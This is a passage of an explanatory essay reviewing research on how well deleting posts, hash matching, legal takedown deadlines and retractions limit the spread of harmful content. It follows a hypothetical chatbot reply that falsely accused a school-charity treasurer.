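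Facebook has its own figures on the posts that outsiders miss. Goldstein and colleagues cite its claim that it deletes up to 90 percent of violations before people are likely to have seen them. Suppose Facebook removes nine harmful posts unseen for every one that gets through, and all ten would have reached equal audiences. If removal prevents 21 percent of the tenth post's engagement, moderation as a whole prevents 92 percent. That is much more than 21 percent, but nearly all of it comes from checks that run before or just after publication. The claim is also hard to verify from outside, and Facebook can count only the violations it knows about.

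The researchers also could not see who removed a post. One organisation in the sample, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, confirmed that it takes down posts about missing children once the children are found. Its 185 deletions came after a mean of 7.3 days. Most other removals instead showed a sharp change at 30 hours that was consistent across pages, so Goldstein and colleagues are probably right to attribute the majority to Facebook.

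### Fewer posts, similar engagement

Facebook's campaign against vaccine misinformation is the best-studied test of whether removing posts reduces people's exposure to a claim. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study discussed at the start, followed 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines. It projected their earlier trends past November 2020, when Facebook began a series of removals, and compared the projections with what happened up to February 2022. Pages and groups that supported vaccination served as a comparison.

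Facebook removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. Posts fell to about half of the projected level on the pages and about a third in the groups, but engagement did not fall with them. In the groups, engagement averaged 33 percent above the projection, compared with 52 percent in the earlier draft. This implies that each remaining group post drew, on average, roughly four times as much engagement as projected.

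Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to the many routes to the same material on Facebook. Pages link to one another, groups repost what pages publish, and the news feed promotes whatever people react to. When Facebook closed one route, motivated users could take another, including links to other platforms. Their simulation fitted the results best when removal shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups without reducing it.

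The evidence is too weak to conclude that removal failed. The estimate for the pages is 27 percent below trend, but the margin of error runs from 72 percent below to 90 percent above, so a large reduction remains possible. The rise in the groups is not statistically significant when compared with the pro-vaccine groups. The removals also began just as COVID-19 vaccines became available, when people on both sides had more reason to talk about them.

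Twitter's removals were followed by a similar split between the accounts it targeted and the rest of the network. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022. After Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation, the most prominent American sceptics produced a much smaller share of vaccine tweets than forecast, but the share from all vaccine-sceptical communities grew from about 25 percent to about 60 percent by the end of 2022. The study avoids causal language because much else changed in those years. It also cites earlier contrary evidence that misinformation on Twitter fell after the company removed 70,000 accounts following the Capitol riot.

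Vaccine scepticism had organised communities and a large audience looking for more sceptical content. Nobody in Feld's town belongs to a movement devoted to accusing her, so deleting the reply is less likely to make people look for a replacement. The vaccine studies' findings should apply better to AI outputs that repeat a claim many people already want to share, such as a popular conspiracy theory.

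### Effects on later behaviour

Deletion may also prevent harm by changing what people post next, an effect that counting the deleted post's audience doesn't measure. The strongest evidence is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and immediately deleted it and warned the commenter if the score passed a higher one.

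A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it. The researchers could therefore compare what happened after comments on either side, as if chance had decided which side each one fell on. This method is called regression discontinuity. User reports and other mechanisms also triggered deletions, so the researchers adjusted for how much the threshold changed a comment's chance of deletion.

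Among first-time offenders, deletion reduced further hidden or deleted comments by about 0.12 per user in the following week, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the deletion threshold. The effect was still present after four weeks. The same users also posted about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but that effect had faded by the third. They seem to have learned to follow the rules while continuing to use Facebook.

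In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also prevented 0.95 later violations per thread, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Most of that drop remained when the researchers excluded comments by the person whose comment was deleted. But deletion also prevented about 13 of the 28 comments that such a thread would otherwise have gained. Violations per comment therefore fell by only about 30 percent, so much of the benefit came from people commenting less. The study found no significant effect in longer threads or from hiding comments.

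This is good evidence for fast, automatic deletion. It provides little evidence about deletion after eight hours, when most of a thread's participants have already read the comment and replied. It also can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning, because commenters got both. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that they could measure the effect only at the thresholds Facebook had chosen, and that comparing deletion with hiding may understate the effect of deletion.

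*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Users whose posts a bot had removed were more likely to keep posting within the rules than users who heard from a human moderator or a shared moderators' account. The shared accounts led the most users to post less. The study counts users as compliant if they neither go quiet nor break a rule again, but it has no comparison group of rule-breakers whose posts stayed up, so some of the compliant users might never have broken a rule again even without a removal.

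*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, a September 2026 paper on simulating such interventions, reviews the field and concludes that no measure works uniformly. It cites research in which many users left or became less toxic after a ban, and research in which others became more toxic.

Deletion doesn't change a chatbot, but the effect on other people in the thread could carry over, since deleting an accusation gives them less to build on. The effect on authors could also carry over to the user who provoked the output, if the platform warns them. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot to insult a neighbour might stop after a warning, but the reader who asked an innocent question about the charity did nothing that a warning could correct.

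### Asking X to remove AI-made nudes

All of this assumes that the platform acts. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues tested this for AI-made images in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, 50 posts in total.

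The researchers reported half of the posts as copyright violations and the other half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. The two types of report were worded as similarly as possible, although X required extra legal wording for the copyright claims. X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, after a mean of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the other 25 during the three weeks the researchers watched. X temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group but took no action against those in the nudity group.

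The sample is small. X removed all the copyright-reported posts of the same picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. The posts also averaged only eight views each over three weeks, and a platform might move faster on a picture that thousands of people were sharing. Still, X removed 25 posts reported for copyright and none of the posts of the same pictures reported under its nudity policy, which is hard to explain by chance. Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to American copyright law, which obliged X to respond to valid claims, whereas nobody could force X to follow its own nudity policy.

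Copyright is a poor tool for most victims. It belongs to whoever took the picture, so victims can't use it against photographs that someone else took. X also gives the complainant's name and address to the account that posted the image, and few people would want their abuser to have those.

In a trial run, the researchers also posted the same picture twice and reported one of the posts. The other stayed up, even when the same account had posted both. Each copy needed its own report, so a victim had to find them all.

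### Forty-eight hours from the request

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, has since made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to let people request removal. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the act, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies it knows of. The rule covers AI-made images as well as real ones, and a violation can cost a platform $53,088.

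The duty to remove copies addresses the failure that Qiwei and colleagues found in their trial run. Platforms can find copies by hashing, which turns a file into a short code that can be compared with the codes of known images. But editing a picture can defeat the match, and a user with an image generator can make another picture of the same person. The act doesn't treat the edited picture or the new one as an identical copy. The act also wouldn't help Feld, since a false statement about embezzlement is not an intimate image.

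Evidence of compliance since May mostly concerns procedures. In the week before the deadline, the news site Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms and found some way to report fake intimate images on all but Apple's App Store. Some were awkward to use, such as Bluesky's, which required people to log in first. Harlan, Jo and Crockett examined seven large platforms in *Mapping the Burden* and concluded that most still keep reported images visible while deciding whether to remove them.

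Enforcement has started, at least formally. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to a dozen sites whose tools digitally undress people in photographs. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked the public to report any platform that missed the 48-hour limit. Advocates told Axios, in *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), that strong compliance would require court cases. Some sites may ignore the law altogether. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that appears to honour no removal requests and offers no formal way to make them.

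None of this measures how long a removal now takes. The act doesn't require platforms to include these requests in their transparency reports, as Harlan and colleagues note, so removal times may stay hard to measure. Repeating the experiment on X with the new form would be one of the more useful studies to do.

### When the clock starts

Britain is adopting the same 48-hour limit for intimate images, according to Harlan and colleagues. Like any deadline that starts with a removal request, it doesn't shorten the time before the request, when most of the delay seems to occur.

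The experiment on X shows how long that time can be. The researchers waited 17 to 19 days before filing the copyright reports, partly to see whether X would find the pictures by itself, and it didn't. X then removed the posts within about a day, which would easily meet the American deadline, but the pictures had already been public for more than two weeks. A picture can stay public that long when the person who would report it doesn't know it exists.

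Even if a victim requested removal the moment a post appeared on one of the pages that Edelson and colleagues tracked, a platform that took the full 48 hours it is allowed would prevent only about a sixth of the engagement.

However, that calculation probably underestimates the benefit of removing intimate images. They can stay online for years, and one later viewer who knows the victim, such as an employer or a relative, may do more harm than hundreds of strangers on the first day. For the same reason, late removal could help Feld more than one would estimate from the engagement figures, if the accusation would otherwise appear in searches for her name.

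### The risk of removing too much

Platforms have a strong incentive to remove whatever people report, because they must decide within two days and face a fine only if they leave an image up. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use it against sex workers who post consensual images, trans people and political speech. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the act gives users no right to appeal a removal and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests.

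The objection comes from victims' advocates as well as people who put free speech first. According to Harlan and colleagues, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, warned that the law is open to abuse because it lacks safeguards against false complaints.

Harlan and colleagues nevertheless want platforms to go further and presume that reported images should come down. The case for this is that a platform can restore a lawful picture after a few days, usually with little harm to the person who posted it, but can't make viewers forget an intimate picture that it left up. This argument is persuasive for intimate images if someone reviews the case and restores what was lawful, but the act doesn't require platforms to do that. How often platforms remove lawful images by mistake is unknown, though transparency reports of the kind Techdirt calls for could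 help answer the question.

The case for removing content before reviewing a complaint is weaker when the complaint is that a statement is false. A reviewer can usually tell what kind of picture something is by looking at it, though consent is harder to judge. Deciding whether a treasurer has a conviction for embezzlement requires checking the records. If a platform deleted every accusation on request and checked it afterward, Feld would get quick relief, but so would a treasurer who had stolen the money.

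## How copies outlive the original

Even a justified deletion removes only the post and whatever the platform has linked to it. When the employee deleted the chatbot's reply about Nora Feld at five o'clock, people had been copying it for hours. The table shows how deletion affects the copies in her case and a few other common kinds of copy.

| Copy | Effect of deleting the reply | What could reach the copy |
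|---|---|---|
| Native repost, made with the network's own button | Disappears with the reply | Nothing else is needed |
| Quote post, with a user's comment above the reply | Loses the reply but keeps the comment | A report to the network |
| Screenshot or download posted again on the same network | None | A report, or software that recognises the image or reads its text |
| Copy on another public platform | None | The same tools, if that platform uses them |
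| Screenshot in a private messaging group | None | Members of the group, or a check on their phones |
| Archived page | None | A removal request to the archive |
| Quotation in a news story | None | A correction by the publisher |
| Search result or AI answer | The link breaks, but an answer may draw on other copies | Delisting by the search company, or a fix by the AI developer |

### Why a screenshot survives

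A native repost displays the original post, so its content disappears when the original is deleted. A screenshot is a separate image file with no link to the reply in the network's database, so it still shows the accusation and the chatbot's name after the reply is deleted. A correction attached to the reply won't appear on the screenshot either. Views of the screenshot also aren't added to the reply's view count, so the company's figure of 18,000 at five o'clock excludes views in the parents' group.

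*Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes six reasons for sharing a picture of a post instead of the post itself. One is convenience, since Facebook shows little more than a link when someone shares a post from X. Users also combine several posts in one image, mark up the text, make jokes with invented posts, or criticise someone without sending them views and notifications. Finally, people save embarrassing posts because they expect the author to delete them. The actor Charlie Sheen deleted a tweet containing his phone number almost immediately, but other users had already captured it.

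Zaki and colleagues use examples to sort these motives. They don't measure how common each motive is or how far the screenshots spread, so the share of copies that escape removal, which the earlier calculation used, remains an assumption. The insurance motive suggests that this share is higher for outrageous posts than for dull ones. If so, people are most likely to have saved the outputs that a developer most wants to delete.

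Deletion also makes fake screenshots harder to disprove. While a post is up, anyone can check a screenshot against it. Once it is gone, real and fake screenshots both show posts that nobody can find. Zaki and colleagues describe a fake tweet attributed to Natalia Solenkova, a doctor in Florida, saying that she wouldn't regret a COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her. People harassed her over it. For a supposed tweet by Elon Musk, the researchers searched the live web and web archives and found no sign that it had existed. Finding no trace is reasonable evidence that a famous account never posted something, but it is much weaker evidence for an obscure account, whose posts may never have been archived.

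In Feld's case, someone could edit the screenshot so that the chatbot appears to accuse her of a second crime. The company could disprove this only if it had kept a record of the deleted reply and was willing to publish it.

### Blocked on Twitter, posted elsewhere

The most detailed measurements of a message moving between platforms concern Donald Trump. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) covers the 1,149 political tweets he posted between November 1, 2020 and January 8, 2021, when Twitter suspended his account. Twitter took no action on 830 of them, put warning labels on 303, and took stronger action against the other 16. Users had to click through a notice to read these, and could quote them but not like, retweet or reply to them. The 16 also include any tweets that Trump had to delete before posting again.

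Twitter's blocks came within an hour on average and stopped further retweets. The tweets it labelled spread further and for longer than those it left alone.

The researchers then searched for the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit during the 24 hours after each tweet. On Facebook and Instagram, the search included text inside images, so it picked up screenshots. People posted the blocked messages more often than the others on all three platforms. On Facebook, the blocked messages appeared on pages with more subscribers and drew more engagement. On Reddit, they appeared in communities with more than five times as many subscribers. On Instagram, however, they drew the least engagement despite being posted more often.

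Sanderson and colleagues warn that none of this proves that blocking pushed the messages onto other platforms. Twitter may have blocked the tweets that were going to spread most anyway, or users may have posted them elsewhere as a substitute or in protest. In the study, the tweets that Twitter blocked were gaining retweets faster than the rest during the first hour, which supports the first explanation. The study included only 16 blocked tweets, so a few from the days around the Capitol riot could dominate the averages.

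Blocking the messages on Twitter didn't stop them from spreading on other platforms. The block may still have reduced their total audience, since they could otherwise have kept spreading on Twitter too. The study can't show how large any reduction was.

These results should apply best to AI outputs that have a ready audience, such as a chatbot's false claim about a presidential candidate. Trump had supporters and opponents on every platform, and the Facebook and Instagram data mostly covered pages and groups with more than 50,000 followers. Hardly anyone on Reddit would care about Feld, the treasurer of a school charity. A copy in a small local group could do Feld more harm, and this kind of study would not detect it.

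### When removal draws attention

Protest posting is one form of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something brings it more attention. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) traces the name to a 2003 lawsuit in which the singer Barbra Streisand sought to have an aerial photograph of her Malibu house removed from an environmental activist's website. She lost the $50 million suit, and the news coverage brought the site more than a million visitors.

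Famous cases like this are a poor guide to how often the effect occurs, because successful removals go unnoticed. A better-measured case is Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. On September 3, 2022, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting it from attacks that overload a website with traffic. According to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), worldwide search interest in the forum rose sevenfold, and visits to its six main web addresses doubled the next day. After a few days, attention fell sharply. The paper describes the effect as relatively rare and occurring mainly in cases people see as a free speech issue.

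That was a highly publicised attempt to disable an entire site, so it is weak evidence about the effect of deleting one post. The Facebook experiment on automatic deletion is more relevant. Deletion reduced activity in short threads there, the opposite of the expected effect if deletions drew more people in, though some people may have continued the argument elsewhere.

Some people specifically look for deleted posts. Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms*, describe a French Twitter account that republished deleted tweets, including some by ordinary users with fewer than a thousand followers. To such collectors, a deletion is a sign that the author may regret the post. To test whether software could pick out the damaging posts, the researchers trained a classifier on more than 4,000 labelled deleted tweets. It scored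 75 percent on a measure that combines how many damaging posts it found with how often it was right, compared with about 48 percent for random guessing.

The proposed defence is to hide each damaging deletion among harmless ones. With two harmless deletions for every damaging one, the classifier's score fell to 42 percent. A company could do the same with its chatbot's replies, but it would have to delete useful answers, and the public would have a less complete record of what the chatbot had posted.

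Quietly deleting an obscure reply probably carries little risk of this kind. The risk rises when many people have already seen the output, or when the deletion looks like an attempt to protect someone powerful. In those cases, it may be better to demote the output than to delete it. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) discusses a video that YouTube deleted, after which users reposted it many times and moved to BitChute, a video site with more hateful content. The paper suggests that this might not have happened if YouTube had left the video up and stopped recommending it. That is plausible, but there is no way to test it for this case.

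### How software recognises a copy

A platform has to find copies before it can remove them. The usual method is hash matching, which is used for reported intimate images, for example. An exact hash is a code that depends on every bit of the file. It almost never produces a false match, but saving the picture again at a slightly lower quality changes the code completely.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image dataset, describes a common version. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then breaks the picture into patterns of light and dark and keeps only the 64 broadest. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1 and each weaker one a 0, which gives a code of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the digits that differ. In that dataset, pairs that differed in up to four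 digits were versions of the same image with small changes in resolution or colour.

A perceptual hash ignores fine detail, so it survives compression and resizing. Cropping or flipping the picture moves its broad patterns, which changes the hash. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested this on PDQ, the perceptual hash that Facebook uses. After a crop that kept 70 percent of each side, PDQ never ranked the original as the best match. It also failed almost completely when the picture was rotated by 15 degrees.

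Newer methods use a neural network trained to give similar codes to pictures with similar content. Two of them still matched 91 and 98 percent of the cropped pictures to the original. But when the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method found the original only 18 percent of the time, and the perceptual hashes never did. A user who screenshots a post makes the same change, probably without meaning to evade a filter.

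A perceptual hash records an image's broad layout, so screenshots of two unrelated replies from the same chatbot could have similar hashes. Software that reads the words in an image would work better for Feld, though it would still miss a paraphrase. Sanderson and colleagues used roughly this method to find screenshots of Trump's tweets.

Hash matching can extend one report to several platforms. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* notes that the FTC encourages platforms to hash the intimate images they remove and share the hashes with services such as StopNCII, where other companies can check for matches. The act itself requires only "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, and the law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is still unclear what that means.

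### The Christchurch video

The best-known test of hash matching came in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gives the company's own figures. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone posted a link on the forum 8chan to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook removed the original within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views.

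During the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, before anyone saw them on its services. Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* points out that this left up to 300,000 copies that got through. Sonderby didn't say how many people watched those, but if 300,000 copies averaged one view each, they would have had 75 times the original's audience.

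Many copies were altered. Facebook and other companies shared more than 800 visually distinct versions through a common database. Recordings of a screen playing the video were especially hard to detect, so Facebook began matching the soundtrack too. YouTube also had a rush of uploads, which peaked at one attempt per second. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported copies on Facebook a year later, although the company had by then removed 4.5 million pieces of related content.

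These figures are old, and today's machine-learning methods would probably catch more of the altered versions. The figures are also Facebook's own and count only the copies it found, so the true share that got through must have been higher than a fifth. Still, the case shows that deleting the original can matter little when thousands of people are determined to spread it, and that matching at upload prevented far more viewing than the deletion did.

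Matching worked as well as it did because every copy came from one recording. It would be far less effective against an AI system that generates something new each time.

### Messages that the platform can't read

WhatsApp can't run any of this matching on its servers. Messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. The company therefore can't check a screenshot against a list or see that the same picture has reached a thousand groups.

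In *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?*, Reis and colleagues (2020) measured how long false images circulate on WhatsApp. They collected messages from more than 400 public political groups in Brazil and 4,200 in India, around the elections of 2018 and 2019, and looked for images that fact-checkers had identified as misinformation. In Brazil, 40.7 percent of shares of these images came after the fact-check. In India, the figure was 82.2 percent, or 71.7 percent without one image that people shared more than a thousand times.

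Those percentages show that publicly debunking an image doesn't stop it from circulating in a place where nobody can remove it centrally. Deleting the original on another site is even less likely to stop it, since members of the group get no explanation of what was wrong. We can't tell from the percentages whether the fact-checks reduced sharing, because if a fact-checker works quickly, most shares will come afterwards even if the fact-check halves the total.

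The pattern looks similar in private groups. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) studied 1,391 widely forwarded messages that volunteers donated from groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. They identified 275 as misinformation, 97 of which fact-checkers had already checked. Members challenged a false message only twice, once in India and once in Indonesia. The researchers think the fact-checks mostly didn't reach these groups, which seems more likely than members reading them and carrying on anyway. The samples are narrow (the Indian volunteers were 31 young men from one village), but the results were much the same in all three countries.

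WhatsApp's main response is to slow forwarding. Users can forward a message to at most five groups, or to one group if it has already been forwarded several times (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025, *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*). The app also labels messages that have been forwarded many times. These measures don't require WhatsApp to read messages, but the forwarding limit is loose. The median group in the paper's Indian data had 104 members, so one person could still send Feld's screenshot to about 500 people. Liu and colleagues also estimated that, despite the limits, harmful messages pass through longer chains and branch more widely than ordinary ones.

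Reis and colleagues propose moving hash matching onto the phone. The app would store the hashes of known false images and check each picture on the sender's phone before encryption and on the recipient's phone after decryption. It could show a warning or refuse to forward the picture, and the company would never need to see the message. The researchers concede that the extra software could create new security weaknesses. People would also fight over who decides what goes on the list, particularly during an election. The system would also have the weaknesses of perceptual hashes, so a large crop would defeat it.

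Another option is a tipline, a service that lets people send a suspicious message to fact-checkers and get an assessment. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites research showing that many of these messages reach tiplines before they appear in data from large public groups, so tiplines can provide an early warning. Tiplines are built for claims that many people encounter. For an accusation in one parents' group, the most effective response is probably for a parent who knows Feld to ask where the screenshot came from.

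### Archives and news stories

Web archives save pages so that people can read them after the originals change or disappear. Some archives made deleted material easier to find than it had been before. Minaei and colleagues describe Removeddit, a site that used an archive of Reddit to display posts and comments that users or moderators had removed. Anyone who wants an archived copy removed has to ask the archive separately.

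Feld may not want every archived copy deleted. If she sues the company, an independent record of what the chatbot wrote and when could be her best evidence, and anyone could also use it to check whether a screenshot had been edited. A sensible compromise would be for the archive to keep the page but hide it from searches for her name.

Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive AI developers use as training data, can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, its executive director, Rich Skrenta, explained in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but the old files still contain them. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that The Atlantic found many New York Times articles in the archive despite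 a removal request made in July 2023. Anyone who had already downloaded the files would still have those articles even if Common Crawl deleted its own copies.

A news story is even less likely to disappear. The site that quoted the accusation against Feld published its own article about it, so deleting the reply gives the site no reason to take the article down and may give it a second story. Feld can ask for a correction or threaten to sue. News coverage can also make its way back into private groups. Garimella and colleagues found television clips circulating in the Indian groups, where they made false stories look more credible. In Feld's town, a link to the article would probably persuade more parents than the screenshot did.

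### Withdrawn claims in AI answers

An AI system can pick up the accusation from any of these copies. It may train on a copy of the web saved before the deletion, or find the news story while searching for an answer to a user's question.

The closest measurements concern retracted scientific papers, which AI systems keep using much as human authors keep citing them. A retraction should be easier for a model to detect than a deletion, because the journal publishes a notice and normally keeps the paper online, marked as retracted, while a deleted post disappears.

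Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted, and when they did recognise a retraction, they often invented the reason. They wrongly reported only 55 retractions in about 49,000 answers about the full texts of other papers.

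Many of the wrong answers stated that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. The models apparently checked the supplied text for a notice instead of recalling one from training. A screenshot of Feld's accusation also has no notice.

Model answers are even less likely to mention a retraction when the user doesn't ask about it. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier test in which Thelwall's team had ChatGPT assess 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the problem.

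Even with web search, AI tools can miss that a paper has been retracted. In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers, while three tools designed for researchers did so for none. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools presented between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "controversial" counted as wrong, and newer models may well do better. But most of these were among the most-cited retracted papers, so the information was not hard to find.

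A Swedish team showed that a few documents can lead chatbots to treat a made-up disease as real. In early 2024, the team invented an illness called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two research reports, one of which had "A Real B.S. Design" in its title, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. The reports have since been removed from the server that hosted them, and it would be useful to know whether the chatbots then stopped treating the disease as real.

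A chatbot that searches for Feld's name next month may well find the news story that quoted the reply, even though the reply itself has been deleted. If the news site has added a correction, the chatbot at least has a chance of getting the facts right.

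## What retractions and corrections change

Deleting the accusation against Feld at five o'clock does not inform the 18,000 people who have already read it. To reach them, somebody has to withdraw the claim publicly. Scientific journals do this when they retract a paper, and X does something similar when it shows a user-written correction under a misleading post. Both practices leave records that researchers can count, but the evidence on how corrections affect people's beliefs comes mostly from psychology experiments.

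### Retraction after the attention has gone

Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, compared 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 that had not been retracted. They matched each retracted paper with five controls from the same journal, published within two years of it. The controls also had a similar number of authors, and their most prominent author had a similar citation record. The study counted mentions using Altmetric, a service that records when social media posts, news stories, blogs and reference sources such as Wikipedia refer to a research paper.

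In the six months after publication, the papers that journals later retracted got more mentions than the controls on all four kinds of platform. The gap was proportionally larger in news and reference sources than on social media and blogs, so editors seem to have been no better than ordinary users at avoiding these papers. The retracted papers still got more mentions on Twitter after Peng and colleagues excluded tweets that expressed doubt, so critics who had spotted the errors don't seem to explain all of the extra attention there. They suggest that exaggerated findings attract readers, and that more people check widely read papers.

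Peng and colleagues found that 80.2 percent of the retracted papers had no mentions in the two months before retraction. Mentions rose afterwards, but the extra ones were about the retraction. Excluding those posts, the retracted papers got no more attention than the control papers, and their mentions declined no faster than before.

The 80.2 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because most papers get few mentions at any time. A better test is how much attention was left for a retraction to prevent. When journals took more than seven months to retract papers, only a very small fraction of the mentions before retraction came in the final month.

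Altmetric mentions also miss important uses of a paper, such as when a doctor looks it up and changes a prescription. Citations are a better record of whether specialists still rely on a paper, and they often continue after a retraction. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, describes the case of Scott Reuben, an American anaesthesiologist who fabricated data in at least 21 articles on pain relief after surgery. Four years after his 2010 conviction for fraud, researchers still regularly cited about half of those articles, and only a quarter of the citing papers clearly noted the retraction. AI systems also have trouble recognising retracted papers.

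### Two messages on one network

LaCroix and colleagues show with a model that false beliefs can survive a retraction even if everyone who hears about it immediately changes their mind. Each member of a network either has never heard the claim, believes it, or knows about the retraction. At each step, the program picks a random member and one of that person's neighbours. If one believes the claim and the other has never heard it, both end up believing it. If one knows about the retraction and the other believes the claim, the believer gives it up. But if one knows about the retraction and the other has never heard the claim, nothing changes, because the person who knows has no reason to mention it.

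The claim can spread to anyone, but the retraction can spread only to people the claim has already reached. LaCroix and colleagues prove that the retraction eventually reaches every believer if people keep talking about both indefinitely and some chain of contacts links everyone in the network. If people share news only for a limited time after hearing it, which is more realistic, the retraction can die out while some people still believe the claim because they never met anyone who knew about the retraction.

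With 100 members who each share news for 200 steps, a later retraction surprisingly leaves fewer believers at the end. An early retraction reaches few people who have heard the claim, so it stops spreading while the claim continues to spread. A later retraction is relevant to almost everyone because they have already heard the claim.

A company would be wrong to delay a correction on this basis. Delay also increases the number of people who believe the claim at some point, and Feld could lose her position in the meantime. The model also doesn't include deleting the claim at its source, which would stop some of the later spread.

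Retractions left fewer believers when they came from the member who had introduced the claim, because they could follow the same paths the claim had taken. In networks with a few very well-connected members, a retraction by one of those members worked better than one by a newcomer. For an AI company, this is a reason to post the correction from the chatbot's own account and in the same thread as the original output, because a statement on the company's website would reach few of the same people.

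*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, by Memon, West and O'Connor, tests a related prediction on real papers. If retractions spread among people who already know the claim, journals should find it easier to retract famous findings than obscure ones. The researchers matched each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and field that had exactly as many citations up to the retraction. They then compared citations over the next five years.

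The most cited papers lost the most citations after retraction. Among papers that had been cited before retraction, the more cited ones also tended to lose a larger share of their citations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Papers with more than 30 citations differed significantly from those with one to eight, but the group in between did not differ significantly from either. More cited papers also got more online attention around the time of retraction, with about one extra mention for every five earlier citations.

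This supports the prediction about fame but not the one about delay, because the time between publication and retraction made no significant difference in the analysis of online attention. Memon and colleagues could not separate papers that rely on a retracted study from papers that cite it as an example of fraud, so the citation counts include both.

### From years to hours

LaCroix and colleagues cite research that found an average of three years between publication and retraction. An AI company may delete a reply within hours, so the finding that retractions come too late doesn't show that deleting a reply after ten minutes would be too late. Specialists may also look up a retracted paper for years, but few people go back to an old chatbot reply.

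Retracting a paper and deleting an AI output have similar limits. Like the Facebook removals, a retraction can reduce only future attention. News that a claim was false has to spread separately from the claim, and is usually less appealing.

LaCroix and colleagues mention one case much closer to a takedown. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an article on the publishing site Medium claimed that the virus strips iron from haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People tweeted the claim thousands of times after the article came down, so its removal clearly didn't stop people from spreading it, though nobody knows how many more would have done so if it had stayed up.

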